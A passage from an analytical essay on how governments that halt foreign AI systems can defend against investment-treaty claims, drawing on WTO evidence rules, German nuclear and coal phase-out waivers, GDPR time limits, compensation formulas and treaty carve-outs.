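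Trade law has more detailed rules for acting on disputed or incomplete evidence. In 1998, in a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that governments may act on a minority scientific view if it comes from qualified and respected sources. Under the organisation's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government that lacks sufficient evidence may take provisional measures, but it must look for better evidence and review the measures within a reasonable time. Investment tribunals don't have to follow these rules, but the rules are a sensible standard for AI, where the evidence changes within months.

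The government should expect a tribunal to ask for:

- tests of the halted system itself, by people who do not work for a competitor;
- a written account from the time of the halt of what harm officials expected, how likely they thought it was, and why milder measures would not have been enough;
- the opinions of experts who disagreed, with the reasons for not following them;
- proof that the owner could see the main evidence and respond, before the halt or soon after it.

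The company's own warnings could help the government. A developer that has published a finding that its model could help people make biological weapons can hardly argue that the danger is imaginary. But general warnings about future AI are weak evidence about the model the government halted.

Secret evidence is harder to use. An intelligence service may have good reasons not to disclose what it knows, and tribunals can protect confidential documents. But a government that presents neither documents nor informed witnesses may lose, as India did in the *Deutsche Telekom* case.

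### Where a halt is most exposed

A halt is easiest to attack if it singles out foreign systems. The Swedish order named two Chinese companies. A rule covering every supplier whose home government can secretly demand its customers' data would be easier to defend, even if it excluded the same two companies. But neutral wording would not help much if the government applied the rule unevenly, for example by letting a domestic model stay on the market after it failed the same safety test.

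Reversing a recent assurance is also risky, as Germany found after it withdrew the 2010 extension. If a regulator certified a model in spring and banned it in autumn, the owner would ask why, and the government would have a good answer if new test results had prompted the ban but not if only the minister had changed.

The third weakness arises when a halt lasts longer than the danger. In *LG&E*, the tribunal excused Argentina only until 26 April 2003, when it considered the emergency over, and held Argentina liable for keeping the measures after that. An AI company might fix a fault in two weeks and then wait a year for permission to restart. The government could have no defence for most of that year, even if it had a complete defence for the two weeks.

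### Licence terms and time limits

A government can reduce these risks by telling owners in advance when it may halt their systems. Under section 17 of Germany's Atomic Energy Act, the authorities may add safety conditions to a licence after granting it. They must revoke the licence if there is a considerable danger that new conditions cannot remove within a reasonable time. An operator that accepts such a licence can hardly claim it expected never to be interrupted.

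Most countries do not license AI models in this way, so the power to suspend would have to come from a general law, a data centre's permit or the government's contract with the owner. Whichever is used should specify who can order a suspension, on what evidence and for how long. A clause letting the minister stop the system at any time for any reason would frighten off investors and would not excuse arbitrary use of the power. Governments competing for data centres should avoid promising to exempt them from future laws, because a halt would then break a specific commitment.

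Article 66 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation provides a model for time limits. It lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own, but only for up to three months. An AI law could similarly let a regulator halt a system immediately, then require an independent panel to confirm, change or end the halt. The owner would know what it had to fix, and the government would have a recent decision to show a tribunal.

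### A compensation formula

Section 18 of the Atomic Energy Act also requires the authorities to pay reasonable compensation if they revoke a licence, but not more than the owner has spent or, for a plant, its current value. They pay nothing if the owner's conduct gave cause for the revocation, or if a considerable danger that arose later in the plant itself made it necessary. Parliament instead closed Vattenfall's reactors by a new law, and the 2021 payment was calculated differently.

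A rule like section 18 would suit AI data centres, and nobody would need to forecast the price of computing to apply it. The invented Polish site cost 400 million euros for property with a life of 20 years and 600 million for chips with a life of five. After two years, the property and the chips would each have a depreciated value of 360 million. The owner gets 320 million from selling them, so the compensation would be 400 million euros. This is close to the loss of 383 million calculated from the existing chips' earnings, and well below the 606 million that included chips the company had not yet bought.

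The formula would not bind a treaty tribunal, which would normally award fair market value for an expropriation. But the tribunal would deduct what the owner had already received, and prompt payment would make the halt look more proportionate. Paying nothing for a system that is itself dangerous also avoids rewarding the developer for building it.

A government that halts a foreign AI system may also face claims from the organisations that use it. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that the Danish operator TDC NET won damages after it had to remove Huawei equipment from its network. The Copenhagen court found that the removal went beyond regulation. If a government orders hospitals or banks to stop using an AI system they have built into their work, it may have to compensate them too, and a treaty defence against the developer would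 not protect it from their claims.

### Paying for a waiver

Compensation alone does not prevent further claims, so Germany made its 2021 payment to the nuclear companies conditional on a waiver. Sections 8 to 10 of the contract, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, work as follows:

- **Section 8 ends the arbitration.** Until the contract took effect the case was only suspended, so Vattenfall could have resumed it if parliament had rejected the deal.
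- **Section 9 rules out new claims.** The companies gave up all further claims connected with the 13th Amendment. They also promised not to challenge the compensation law, not to support anyone else who did, and to keep the companies they controlled from suing. A company that breaks these promises must cover Germany's losses and legal costs.
- **Section 10 excludes treaty arbitration** over the contract or the compensation law, and expressly mentions Article 26 of the ECT.

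A company that breaches the waiver loses its compensation and must repay everything it has received, with interest at two percentage points above the German base rate from the date of the breach. Vattenfall would have to repay 1.425 billion euros before it could hope to win anything from a new tribunal. The companies can still enforce the contract in the German courts, and can challenge tax bills and ordinary nuclear safety orders.

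Germany obtained a similar waiver in its coal phase-out, but at an earlier stage. In February 2021 it signed a contract with RWE and LEAG, the main operators of lignite (brown coal) power plants. The companies accepted closing dates up to 2038 and gave up legal action over the phase-out, including ECT arbitration, in return for 4.35 billion euros. LEAG had Czech owners, so a treaty claim was possible. The coal contract came within months of the coal law and before either company had sued over it, whereas the nuclear contract ended a dispute that had lasted nine years. Germany also planned to spread the coal payments over about 15 years, which gives the companies a continuing reason to keep their promise.

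The coal contract did not cover every owner. Hard-coal plants came under a separate scheme of auctions and later compulsory closures, and Azienda Elettrica Ticinese, the Swiss shareholder in the Lünen plant, could bring its claim. A government halting an AI data centre should therefore get signatures from the parent company, any holding company in a third country, the minority shareholders and the lenders. The waiver should explicitly mention treaty arbitration, because tribunals are reluctant to infer that an investor has given it up.

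The government will normally have to pay for such a waiver. It could demand one in advance as a condition of a licence, but an investor might later argue that it had no real choice, and companies that can invest elsewhere might do so.

### Treaty carve-outs and disguised protectionism

A government that changes the treaty does not have to negotiate with each owner. The best-known example is Article 29.5 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a 2016 trade agreement between twelve countries. It allows a government to deny investors arbitration over "a tobacco control measure", which includes rules on the production, sale, packaging and advertising of tobacco products. The government can do this even after an investor has filed a claim, and the tribunal must then dismiss the claim. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2017, but the other eleven countries kept the tobacco provision in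 the version that took effect in 2018.

A carve-out works better than a general statement that governments may protect the public. The trade agreement between Canada and Colombia has an exception for environmental measures, which Colombia invoked after banning mining in a high-altitude wetland. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), the majority held that the exception allowed the ban but did not remove the duty to compensate the mining company. (In 2024 the tribunal awarded no damages, because the company had not proved its loss.) A carve-out for AI should therefore state that investors cannot bring claims over the measures it covers, or that the state owes no compensation for them.

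The obvious objection is that governments would abuse it, since many want a successful AI industry of their own. If calling a measure "AI safety" were enough to prevent arbitration, a government could ban the leading foreign model, let a local company take over its customers and owe no compensation. The Indian files show that officials sometimes choose the most legally convenient justification.

Supporters of carve-outs can reply that a company denied arbitration still has other remedies. It can go to the national courts, and under the tobacco provision its home government can still bring a case against the other state. They can add that banning a good foreign product hurts the country's own businesses, which have to use a worse one. This reply is reasonable for tobacco, which is easy to define and plainly harmful, but it is weaker for AI. AI is part of a growing number of products, so a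 broad carve-out could cover much of the economy, and a company's home government may not want to start a dispute on its behalf.

A narrower carve-out would answer most of the objection. It could cover only temporary halts based on published safety tests that also apply to domestic systems. But if arbitrators decide whether a halt meets those conditions, the government still faces the arbitration it wanted to avoid.

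Treaties already have a solution to this problem for taxes. Under the United States model treaty, an investor who claims that a tax is an expropriation must first refer the question to the tax authorities of both countries. If both authorities agree within 180 days that the tax is not an expropriation, the claim cannot go ahead. Two countries could give their AI regulators the same role. A government with a good safety case would have a fair chance of persuading the other country's experts. A government that was protecting a local company probably would not, and the investor could then continue to arbitration.
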